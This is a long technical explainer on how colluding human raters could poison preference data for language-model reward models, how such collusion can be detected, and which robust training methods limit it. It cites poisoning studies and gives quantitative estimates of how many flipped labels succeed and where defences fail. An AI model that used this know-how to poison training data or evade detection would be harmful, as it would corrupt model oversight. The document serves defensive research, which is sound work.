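Ten raters with 500 false labels would just meet that minimum. If they all used the same trigger, honest comparisons on similar subjects could provide the contrast that makes it work, so a larger data set might help the raters. But nobody has shown this for comparisons. Clarke and colleagues tested a small image classifier and supervised fine-tuning on two small language models, and the result depended on the training algorithm.

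### What the added comparisons are about

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the clean data that the researchers added. Hardt and colleagues' bound makes this easy to see if one counts examples instead of shares. The total size of the data set then drops out:

$$S\ge 1-\Delta\cdot\frac{\text{honest examples that contain the signal}}{\text{the group's examples}}.$$

The table applies this to the ten raters' 500 labels, with $\Delta$ at 0.5.

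| Honest comparisons that contain the signal | Guaranteed success with 10,000 comparisons | Guaranteed success with 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | about 90% | under 1% |

The table shows a pattern rather than a forecast, because the bound describes an ideal classifier and an attack can still succeed when the guarantee is near zero. For a secret trigger that no honest rater uses, the number of false labels matters, and a larger data set offers no protection. For a common subject, honest labels accumulate as the data set grows, so what matters is the group's share of the labels on that subject. Souly and colleagues' backdoors are close to the first row. A group that wants longer answers from a chatbot is far below the last row, because almost every comparison bears on length.

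A growing data set also dilutes a colluding group only if other people supply the new labels. If ten of a project's 100 equally busy raters collude, they contribute 10% of the labels however long the project lasts, and their false labels can increase as fast as the data set grows. Hiring another 100 honest raters would halve their share of new labels. But if the group rates only medical answers, hiring lawyers to rate legal ones wouldn't reduce its share of the medical labels.

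If the group leaves, its lasting effect may depend on how the developer uses later data. Souly and colleagues trained a model until a trigger made it switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. A developer who keeps training the same reward model on new, honest comparisons might see a similar decline. A developer who retrains from scratch on all the data collected so far would include the group's old labels each time.

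## Finding colluders in the pattern of ratings

A colluding group gains influence by labelling consistently, but that consistency may also expose it. When raters work independently, their mistakes coincide only by chance. Researchers have developed several methods for finding raters whose labels coincide too often, mostly for tasks with a right answer, such as identifying the breed of a dog in a photograph. Most of these methods need redundancy, because they can compare two raters only on items that both have labelled.

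### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The simplest way to combine raters' labels is a majority vote, which counts every rater equally. In the late 1970s the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates the right answers and each rater's reliability together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) treats this model as the starting point for most later work.

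The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has a true label, which nobody sees. It also assumes that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each possible label when a particular label is true, and that raters make errors independently. For comparisons, a rater has one accuracy when the answer shown first is better and another when the second is better. The one-coin model is a simpler version in which rater $i$ is right with the same probability $p_i$ on every item, as if tossing a weighted coin.

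A program can fit the model by starting from the majority vote, scoring each rater against it, giving higher-scoring raters more weight, and repeating the scoring with the weighted vote until the results settle. Under the one-coin model with two options, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p_i$ is $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. That is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so a single rater at 90% outvotes two at 70%.

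Colluders can exploit this procedure because raters who always agree make one another look accurate. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) gives the simplest case, in which two of three raters always submit the same label. Their label wins every majority vote, even if they chose it at random.

### What independent raters' agreement looks like

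To see how collusion shows up, write a rater's label as +1 for the answer shown first and −1 for the other. Let $s_i=2p_i-1$, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. The product of two raters' labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. For independent raters, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j]=s_i s_j.$$

Each label is the true label multiplied by +1 if the rater is right and by −1 if not, and that factor averages $s_i$. Multiplying two labels together squares the true label, which always gives 1, so the formula holds without knowing the right answers.

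Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their values of $s$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the average products are 0.48 for raters 1 and 2, 0.32 for raters 1 and 3, and 0.24 for raters 2 and 3. A developer who sees only these products can recover $s_1$, because $s_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $s_1 = 0.8$.

With more raters, the products fill a square table, called a rank-one matrix because a single list of numbers, one per rater, determines every entry outside the diagonal. If a fourth rater is also right 70% of the time, the product for raters 3 and 4 should be 0.16. But if rater 4 copies rater 3 on a quarter of the items, it rises to 0.37. Raters 3 and 4 still agree with raters 1 and 2 as often as before, so no list of four numbers fits the whole table.

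### Three ways to use the broken pattern

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) recovers the honest raters' skills by ignoring extreme-looking agreement rates. The method assumes a limit, $F$, on how many adversaries any rater shares items with, and starts with a guess at everyone's skill. It uses the agreement rate between raters $i$ and $j$ to estimate the product of their skills, then divides by $j$'s estimated skill to get one estimate of $i$'s. For each rater, it discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest of these estimates and averages the rest. It repeats this process until the estimates stop changing, then combines the labels in a weighted vote.

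Whether this works depends on which raters share items. Ma and Olshevsky prove that if the developer chooses the overlapping pairs at random, the method can tolerate adversaries making up a share of about $1/(2\log\log n)$ of $n$ raters. That share falls towards zero as $n$ grows, but so slowly that it would still be about 16% with ten billion raters. The theorem is about very large numbers of raters, so it is little assurance for a team of 40.

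The researchers also added simulated adversaries to 17 public data sets and compared the method with 12 others. The method made the fewest errors on 16 of the data sets. On five large data sets, it was the only one that still worked when about half of the raters were adversaries. On some of the original data sets, with no adversaries added, other methods did better.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, estimate the dependence between raters instead of filtering it out. If $\varepsilon_j$ and $\varepsilon_k$ are two raters' error rates, their probability of agreeing is

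$$1-\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_k+2\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k+2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{jk}.$$

The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}_{jk}$, is positive if raters $j$ and $k$ tend to make errors on the same items, and zero if either follows the one-coin model. The method takes three raters, temporarily assumes they are honest, and calculates their error rates from how often they agree. It then uses these rates to calculate the other raters' error rates and covariances. It repeats this for many trios and searches for a solution in which enough raters have low error rates and covariances near zero.

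"Enough" means that at least $n/2+2$ of the $n$ raters are honest and right more than half the time, so a team of 100 could include up to 48 adversaries who collude perfectly. Kleindessner and Awasthi report that the method clearly outperformed earlier ones on artificial and real data that contained adversaries. But their guarantee improves very slowly with more data. The error in the estimates is at most proportional to the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, which shrinks with the square root of the number of shared items, so halving the guaranteed error would take 256 times as many shared items. Ma and Olshevsky add that the guarantee requires most raters to label most items.

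Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, sort the raters into two groups. They use the full Dawid-Skene model, in which the honest raters' columns of the agreement table follow a slightly richer pattern, with rank at most $K^2$ for $K$ possible labels. They first separate this pattern from isolated oddities in the table. They then try to write each rater's column as a mixture of other raters' columns, and group raters whose columns can be built from one another. Finally, they merge the suspected adversaries' labels into one label per item, so that the suspects count as a single rater.

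This method doesn't need an honest majority if the developer can name one trustworthy rater, because that rater's group must be the honest one. In principle, five honest raters out of 100 would be enough for items with two options. In a test with 60 artificial raters, three possible labels and 5,000 items, the program found almost all the adversaries when they gave the same wrong label on half the items and the right one on the rest. The Dawid-Skene model without any defence did worse than a majority vote in that test, which confirms that weighting raters by apparent reliability can help colluders.

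The results were worse when the adversaries made ordinary mistakes on the items they weren't trying to corrupt. If they corrupted only a small share of items, the program put everyone in one group and found no adversaries. On some of the six real data sets, accuracy also dipped when adversaries were just 10% of the raters. Traganitis and Giannakis think the grouping step may work poorly when groups differ greatly in size. A few raters who falsify labels on one subject would pose both difficulties.

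### Scoring raters by their conflicts

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) makes no assumption about how adversaries behave. It penalises raters more heavily when they are on the less popular side of a disagreement. When an item receives both possible labels, the raters on each side split one penalty point equally. If four raters prefer answer A and one prefers B, each of the four gets 0.25 and the dissenter gets 1. A rater's score is their average penalty over all the items they labelled.

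A coordinated group can use this scoring against honest raters. If five colluders and two honest raters are on opposite sides of a comparison, each colluder gets 0.2 points and each honest rater gets 0.5. So Jagabathula and colleagues offer a stricter version, in which one person on each side takes the whole point and the program spreads the points as evenly as it can. If five colluders are alone on their side of 500 comparisons, they take 500 points between them, an average of 100 each, however well they coordinate.

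In five real data sets, removing up to ten of the worst-scoring raters before combining the remaining labels with six standard methods improved accuracy by 9.8% on average. This shows that the scores can find raters who make the data worse, but not that those raters were malicious. Detection also has a theoretical limit, since $k$ skilled adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from $k$ honest raters, whatever the scoring method.

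### Raters who copy one another

Few studies in this area have data on real colluders who admitted what they did. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses data from an e-commerce company in which 123 people rated 20 products from 1 to 10. Of these people, 36 later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11. They wanted to be paid without doing the work, so one member of each group rated the products and the others copied the ratings with small changes.

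The researchers' program subtracts each product's average rating, so that only a rater's departures from the average remain. It then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of raters,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

and flags pairs above 0.85. Two people whose ratings of three products differ from the average by (2, −1, 3) and (2, −2, 3) have a similarity of 0.97. Someone with (−1, 2, 1) has a similarity of −0.11 to the first of them.

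The program classified 93.5% of the raters correctly and found about 95% of the colluders. About one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted to colluding. They may have had similar tastes, or colluded without admitting it. When the researchers counted each group as a single rater, the largest error that collusion caused in a product's average rating fell from 18% to 3%.

Comparisons would be a harder test, because a choice between two answers gives less information than a rating out of ten. These colluders also copied nearly all their ratings. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues leave raters who collude only occasionally to later work, but point out that people who want to promote or sink a product tend to rate most items normally and only a few targets dishonestly, so methods for catching lazy copiers may miss them.

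Song and colleagues took up that problem. Their method, PROCAP, gives each pair of raters a probability $H$ of colluding on any shared item. It assumes that colluders always submit the same label, so the pair's agreement rate is

$$H+(1-H)\,a,$$

where $a$ is how often they would agree if they worked independently. The method estimates $H$ for each pair together with everyone's accuracy. It also applies a penalty that sets $H$ to zero unless the evidence for collusion is strong enough. Because it works pair by pair, a rater can collude with different people on different items. Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method identifies the colluding pairs correctly as the number of items grows without limit.

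### Lockstep behaviour

Websites with public ratings faced organised manipulation long before AI companies hired raters. Song and colleagues recall that in 2004 Amazon's Canadian site accidentally revealed the names of thousands of book reviewers, and many anonymous reviews turned out to be by the authors' friends, relatives or competitors. Such sites have no answer key either, so their security teams often look for accounts that act on the same targets at the same times.

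CopyCatch, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues described in 2013, searched Facebook for groups of accounts that had liked the same pages within the same short periods. It starts with a few accounts and finds the pages and times they have in common. It then adds other accounts that match and adjusts the pages and times, repeating these two steps until the group stops changing. Members don't have to match on every page.

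SynchroTrap (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) measures how similar two accounts are by dividing the number of actions they share, such as liking the same page at about the same time, by the number of different actions they took in total. It then groups similar accounts into clusters. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns.

Colluding accounts can hide among honest users by also liking popular pages. FRAUDAR (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) limits the benefit of this camouflage. It treats the data as a network that links accounts to their targets, and gives less weight to links to popular targets. It then repeatedly removes the least suspicious account or target, and reports the densest network that remained at any step. On Twitter, it found a group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing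 that they used services that sell followers.

These methods suit the votes of ordinary chatbot users, who choose when to vote and what to ask about. They would work less well on hired raters, because when a vendor releases a batch of tasks and everyone rushes to claim them, as on Katya's project, honest raters also work on the same items at the same time. A developer could instead look for raters who make the same kinds of choices, such as preferring answers that praise a certain company. But CopyCatch and SynchroTrap were built to find large groups, so five raters might not stand out.

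### How many shared comparisons detection takes

Occasional collusion is hard to detect. Suppose that 100 raters are each right 70% of the time. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the comparisons they share. If two colluding raters copy answers on a share $H$ of their shared comparisons, their agreement rate rises by $0.42H$, according to Song and colleagues' formula.

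Some honest pairs will also agree unusually often by luck, and 100 raters form 4,950 pairs. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%, the developer should flag only pairs whose agreement is about 4.3 standard deviations above 58%. For $n$ shared comparisons, one standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.58\times0.42/n}$, or about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$. The excess reaches the threshold when

$$n\approx\frac{25}{H^2}.$$

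| Share of comparisons the pair copies | Agreement rate | Shared comparisons for an even chance of detection | Shared comparisons for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 79% | 100 | 160 |
| 1 in 5 | 66% | 630 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 62% | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 10,000 | 17,000 |

A pair of raters who collude a tenth as often is 100 times as hard to detect. Traganitis and Giannakis likewise found that adversaries who corrupted few items escaped notice.

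Even in the easiest case, the developer needs many comparisons labeled by more than one rater. If two raters chosen at random from 100 label each comparison, the developer needs 495,000 comparisons, about three times as many as in Anthropic's 2022 data set, for every pair of raters to share 100. For every pair to share 10,000, the developer needs almost 50 million. If five raters label each comparison, each comparison covers ten pairs, so the developer needs a tenth as many comparisons and a quarter as many labels.

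The developer can detect collusion with less data by testing whole groups instead of pairs. Five colluders form ten pairs that all agree too often, and their combined excess agreement is easier to distinguish from luck. There are about 75 million possible groups of five among 100 raters, so the threshold has to rise to about 6.1 standard deviations. Even so, if each pair shares different comparisons, a group that colludes on one comparison in 20 would reach that threshold after about 2,000 shared comparisons per pair instead of 10,000.

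Testing one subject at a time helps even more if the group's false labels all concern the same subject. Suppose the colluders target the 5% of comparisons that mention a certain company, and always follow their rule on those. An honest pair would agree on 34 such comparisons in a row about once in 100 million times. That is rare enough to stand out even if the developer tests all 4,950 pairs on 1,000 different subjects. A colluding pair would need only about 680 shared comparisons to have 34 that mention the company, and the developer could then detect them if the company is on its list of subjects.

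### Why preferences are harder

All these figures assume that honest raters agree only because both recognise the better answer and that every comparison is equally difficult, but neither is true of real preference data. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on easy comparisons and 50% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. They are still right 70% of the time overall, but honest pairs agree on 66% of comparisons instead of 58%. A test based on the 58% figure would make every honest pair seem to copy on about one comparison in five. Kleindessner and Awasthi's covariance term also picks up this effect, so it doesn't distinguish collusion from shared difficulty. A developer can reduce the problem by measuring each label against other raters' votes on the same comparison, much as KhudaBukhsh and colleagues subtract each product's average, but that takes several labels per comparison.

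Many projects don't have multiple ratings of the same item. OpenAI had only one rater label most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so agreement rates can't be calculated for those comparisons. To look for colluders in such data, a developer would first have to pay for second ratings of at least a sample.

Shared opinions are harder to deal with than shared difficulty. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes a study in which Kairam and Heer grouped people by how they had marked up Twitter posts and Wikipedia documents. The groups disagreed in systematic ways, and Kairam and Heer used these differences to identify themes in the responses. A collusion detector treats the same kind of pattern as evidence of misconduct.

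A project of 100 raters might include ten honest raters from the same religious minority. Suppose one comparison in five touches on religion. The ten agree with one another on 90% of those and on 58% of the rest, like everyone else, so their overall agreement rate is about 64%. A typical pair of them would cross the 4.3-standard-deviation threshold after about 1,100 shared comparisons, much sooner than colluders who copy on one comparison in 20. Testing by subject would flag them even sooner.

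Reputation scores also put such raters at a disadvantage. Where truth is subjective, Jagabathula and colleagues define it as the majority opinion of the population, so anyone who sincerely disagrees with the majority accumulates penalties. A developer who removed the raters with the worst scores might lose the only ones who notice when an answer insults their community. The reward model would then become more biased toward the majority's taste, even without an attacker.

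A larger share of accusations is also false when colluders are rare. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' figures imply that their program flagged about 7% of the people who hadn't admitted to colluding. That is tolerable when almost a third of raters collude. If the same error rates applied to 1,000 raters, five of them colluders, the program would flag about 70 honest people along with the five. Flagged raters can lose their income, so a developer would need other evidence before acting on a flag, such as account records or a blind review of the disputed labels.

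### Two consistent blocs

Even a perfect measurement of who agrees with whom can't always show who is honest. Suppose 100 raters label the same 1,000 comparisons and agree on 950 of them. On the other 50, which concern one company, half of the raters always prefer the answer that praises the company and the other half always prefer the answer that criticises it.

The company might have paid the raters who favour it, or a rival might have paid the critics. Both explanations lead to exactly the same labels, so a program that uses only the labels must produce the same result in both cases. If it flags one side as colluders, it will be wrong in one of them. Nobody may have colluded at all, and the raters may simply disagree about the company.

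Kleindessner and Awasthi prove a formal version of this for raters who are all right more than half the time. They construct a set of agreement rates with two solutions. In one, the first half of the raters make few errors and work independently, while the others make many errors and depend on one another. In the other, the halves swap roles. Their method therefore requires slightly more than half of the raters to be honest.

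Most of the other methods also assume an honest majority, but an honest majority across the whole project doesn't guarantee one on every subject. If only nine raters can judge medical answers in Portuguese and five of them collude, the four honest raters look like the outliers. Someone with enough Sybil accounts could also create a false majority on a larger scale.

To break the tie, the developer needs information from outside the labels. For Traganitis and Giannakis, one trusted rater is enough. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that honest raters can be a minority if a manager personally checks some of the items, and that the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of raters. Gold items can serve a similar purpose.

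Each of these solutions works well when the items have right answers. But when raters report preferences, the trusted rater or the manager also has opinions and may belong to one of the two blocs. If the developer picks someone who likes the company, the method will classify the company's critics as the adversaries, whether or not anyone paid them.

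## Training methods that limit what any group can do

A developer who can't tell colluders from honest raters can still try to limit how far any group's labels move the model. With these training methods, the developer doesn't accuse anyone, so no honest rater loses income because of a false alarm. Several already existed for ordinary classifiers, but they have done poorly on preference data.

### General defences against poisoning

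Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences against their promotion and demotion attacks. Spectral outlier removal and Meta-Sift look for unusual examples and drop them before training. Loss outlier removal trains a model, drops the comparisons that the model fits worst, and trains again. In these tests it dropped 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker could flip, but a real developer would have to guess how many the attacker could flip. ALIBI randomises the data and then uses Bayesian statistics to correct for the noise.

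| Domain | Spectral outlier removal | Loss outlier removal | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Clear effect on Hopper and Walker, but not on Reacher |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Usually close to ALIBI | Limited effect |
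| Product recommendation | Little effect | Little effect | Cut success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

The best result in the table is ALIBI's on product recommendation, with 10% of labels flipped. But ALIBI failed on language-model safety, where the attacker had flipped only 0.3%. Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because it requires too much repeated training.

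Dropping the comparisons that fit the reward model worst is a weak defence because many honest labels also fit badly. Suppose a quarter of the 30,000 safety comparisons contradict the model, about the same share as in Rando and Tramèr's test, and the defence drops 135 comparisons to try to remove 90 flipped labels. If the flipped labels fit no worse than the 7,500 honest labels that contradict the model, the defence will catch only one or two of them. They may even fit better, because the attacker flips clusters of similar comparisons, and training on one false label makes the model more likely to agree with the others in its cluster.

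### Trimming by potential damage

Trim-K, a defence that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, ranks comparisons by how much damage a flipped label could do and drops the top $K$, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. It does not try to judge which labels are false.

The score of a comparison is $s=\beta\lVert d\rVert$, the length of the constant gradient shift that a flip causes. Swapping the winner and the loser reverses $d$ but doesn't change its length, so colluders can't hide a comparison by flipping it.

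In the earlier example with warmth and practical advice, the three comparisons have $d$ values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). With $\beta$ at 1, their scores are 1, 1 and 1.41. Trim-1 therefore drops comparison 3, whose label the rater flipped. Training on the other two gives warmth and advice equal weights of 0.40, so the model gives each answer in comparison 3 a 50% chance. Without trimming, the warmer answer's chance would have been 36% with the flipped label and 64% with honest labels. Trimming removed the false label but also the only evidence that raters cared more about warmth than advice.

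Yang and colleagues separate these two effects. Compare the gradient of the trimmed, attacked data with the gradient of the full, honest data. If $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score among $N$ comparisons, the distance between them is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{bias from trimming}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}}.$$

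The bound on surviving flips depends on $s_{(K+1)}$ because that is the highest score left after trimming. It covers every set of up to $K$ flips, including those chosen by an attacker who knows about the defence. Dividing the bound by a measure of the loss's curvature gives a limit on how far the trained weights can be from those that honest labels would have produced.

The bound doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing. Without a defence, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is less than the limit on trimming bias alone. With 10,000 comparisons, $K=100$, an average score of 1.5 among the top 100 and a score of 0.5 for the next one, the flips can shift an undefended model's gradient by up to 0.015. Trimming lowers the limit on surviving flips to 0.005 but allows a bias of up to 0.020. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is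 below 0.010, for example because the dropped comparisons carried much the same information as the rest.

Soft-Trim-K is a gentler version that keeps every comparison but gives the top $K$ less weight. The comparison ranked $r$ gets a weight of $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight rises with $r$. In the main experiment, the highest-scoring comparison got about 9% of its normal weight, and one halfway down the top $K$ got 30%.

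### Results of trimming

Yang and colleagues flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons (30%) from Stanford Human Preferences and gave the defences the correct number of flips. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. The table shows how far each trained model ended up from one trained on honest labels, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where lower is better. The extra penalty in some rows grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

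| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring comparisons | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with no defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with extra penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with extra penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with extra penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

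Trim-K did best when the attacker had flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K drops. The targeted attack is more realistic, since colluders want a particular outcome, and trimming alone did worse against it than no defence. Trim-K dropped 48,000 comparisons, but these included only 42% of the flipped ones, so it also discarded almost 28,000 honest labels. About 25% of the remaining data was still poisoned. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the extra penalty, and trimming reduced the distance by another 9%.

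At a lower poisoning rate, the defences could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three data sets. With 5% of labels flipped, undefended DPO ended up 0.010 to 0.015 from the honest model on a simpler version of the same measure. Every method with the extra penalty ended up at least twice as far away, mostly because the penalty also restrains learning from honest labels. The attack was weak at that rate and remained far from its target. Still, 5% is closer than 30% to what a few raters could supply.

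The developer also has to guess $K$. The guarantee no longer applies if the guess is too low, and trimming discards good data if it is too high. With $K$ at 48,000 and no attack, Trim-K ended up 0.018 from the honest model and Soft-Trim-K 0.007. In another test, Yang and colleagues chose $K$ by checking each option against an honestly trained model, which a real developer wouldn't have. Even then, only 15 of the 36 choices were at least as high as the true number of flips.

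The two answers differ most in high-scoring comparisons, so these are often the most informative. A group that wants to promote one company would flip comparisons that mention it, whatever their scores. Trimming might miss most of those flips and still remove useful labels on other subjects.

The guarantees cover only log-linear models, in which scores stay fixed during training. Yang and colleagues also tried a very small neural network with 30% of labels flipped. Trim-K with the extra penalty again beat the penalty alone, by 19%, and trimming without the penalty again did worse than no defence. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps helped slightly. They haven't tested the method by training a whole language model.

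### Losses designed for random noise

Other methods keep all the comparisons and change the loss. If each label has the same independent chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the developer can correct for that on average. Let $z$ be the model's lead for the recorded winner and $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ the usual loss. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon}=\ell(z)-\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,z.$$

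With $\epsilon$ at 0.3, the correction subtracts $0.75z$ from the loss, which rewards the model for widening the lead of every recorded winner. When errors are random, 70% of the labels on every subject are correct, so this term restores the honest preference that the errors weakened.

Colluders violate the assumption behind the correction. If they have falsified most labels on one subject, the correction pushes the model further towards their side on that subject. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, this loss produced a model at a distance of 0.010 from the honest model with random flips, the best result of any method. With targeted flips the distance was 1.079, almost four times that of undefended DPO. A different loss, which gives less weight to comparisons that fit badly, reached 1.066. Once false labels have shaped the model, honest labels start to fit badly and get less weight.

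Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat false labels as rare outliers. Their method, R³M, estimates the rewards and the outliers together, with a penalty that keeps the outliers few. They prove that with enough data it recovers the true rewards, provided that the share of false labels shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. A group that leaves after its first 500 labels would meet that condition, but one that keeps supplying 5% of the labels would not.

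### Guarantees for a fixed share of false data

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow the attacker to alter a constant share $\varepsilon$ of the data, including the answers as well as the labels. To fit the reward model, they look for the weights and the subset of comparisons that agree best, leaving out a share $\varepsilon$:

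$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

Searching every subset of comparisons would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the weights and keeping the comparisons that fit best, until the improvement is negligible. This resembles the loss outlier removal that failed in Wu and colleagues' tests, but as a safeguard, Mandal and colleagues also compute a range of plausible weights around the estimate and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in that range.

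The limit on how much performance the final model can lose depends on the variety of the data. If the comparisons cover every feature well, the limit grows almost in proportion to the share of false data, $\varepsilon$, so cutting that share from 5% to 0.05% makes the limit nearly 100 times smaller. Under weaker conditions, the limit grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or even $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and the same cut makes it only 10 times or about 3 times smaller.

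These guarantees assume a linear reward and a known $\varepsilon$. They are also weakest on narrow subjects, where colluders would probably choose to work, because the comparisons there are less varied and the group's share of them can be much higher.

### Taking a median across raters

All these methods ignore who supplied each label. A developer can instead fit a separate reward model to each rater's labels and combine the results so that no rater has much influence.

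Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why a simple average of raters' preferences is easy to manipulate. Suppose one rater values only warmth and another only advice. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of warmth and no advice. If both raters are honest, A wins. But if the first rater pretends to dislike advice as much as they like warmth, this cancels the second rater's preference and B wins. The dishonest rater's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the total for both raters falls from 1 to 0.75.

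A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable total satisfaction, which is 2.5% for a team of 40. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. They avoid this worst case by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others.

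Under that assumption, they propose taking the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Suppose five raters differ on how much to reward an answer for praising a certain company. Their honest weights are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The table shows what happens if the raters least favourable to the company collude and label as if their weights were 10.

| Colluders | Weights | Mean | Median |
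|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 10 | 2.14 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 10, 10 | 4.14 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 10, 10, 10 | 6.12 | 10 |

One colluder multiplies the mean by 21 but barely moves the median. With two colluders, the median is still no higher than the weight of the honest rater who likes the company most. Three colluders control the median and gain more from it than they would from the mean. The median also counts each account equally, so a rater who does 4% of the work has no more influence than one who does 0.1%, but someone with several Sybil accounts is counted once for each.

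In practice, the developer has to estimate each person's weights from their labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the options, a rater can gain at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$ by lying, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels per rater. The final model falls short of the best possible one by at most about

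$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

More raters bring the median closer to the average opinion, but they also require more separate estimates. If a developer expands a team from 10 to 40 raters, each must supply 16 times as many labels to keep the estimation error from growing. The results are theoretical and cover only linear reward models.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters are self-interested, not saboteurs. Each rater wants a model that suits their own taste, and lies only if that helps them get it. Strategyproofness removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't stop a bribed rater from labelling as someone who sincerely favours the company would. It also covers only a rater who lies alone, so raters might still gain by coordinating. Taking the median still limits what a minority can achieve, whatever its motives.

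*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can start to act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their choices. They can exaggerate because the reward model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if raters were perfectly consistent and could misreport only which answer they prefer, standard RLHF would approach a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. Real raters are rarely that consistent, and a group with enough weight on an issue could still win the vote on it.

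### Limiting each rater's share

The simplest method is to limit how much of the data one person supplies. Wu and colleagues recommend hiring many raters and giving each a small part of the work, though they don't test this.

If the labels already exist, the developer can reduce the weight of the busiest raters, but this is wasteful. If each of Anthropic's 20 busiest raters had supplied exactly 4% of the data, cutting each one's weight to a quarter would discard 60% of the data set's total weight. The 20 would still hold half of what remained, so any five of them would have 12.5% instead of 20%. Recruiting more raters reduces a group's share without discarding anything. A developer would also need to apply the limit to each subject separately, so that a group couldn't dominate a narrow one.

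Training a separate reward model on each group of raters is a compromise between training one model for all raters and one for each rater. Suppose a developer divides 100 raters into 20 fixed groups of five, trains a reward model on each group's labels and uses the median score. Five colluders can affect at most five of the 20 models, so the median stays within the range of the unaffected models' scores.

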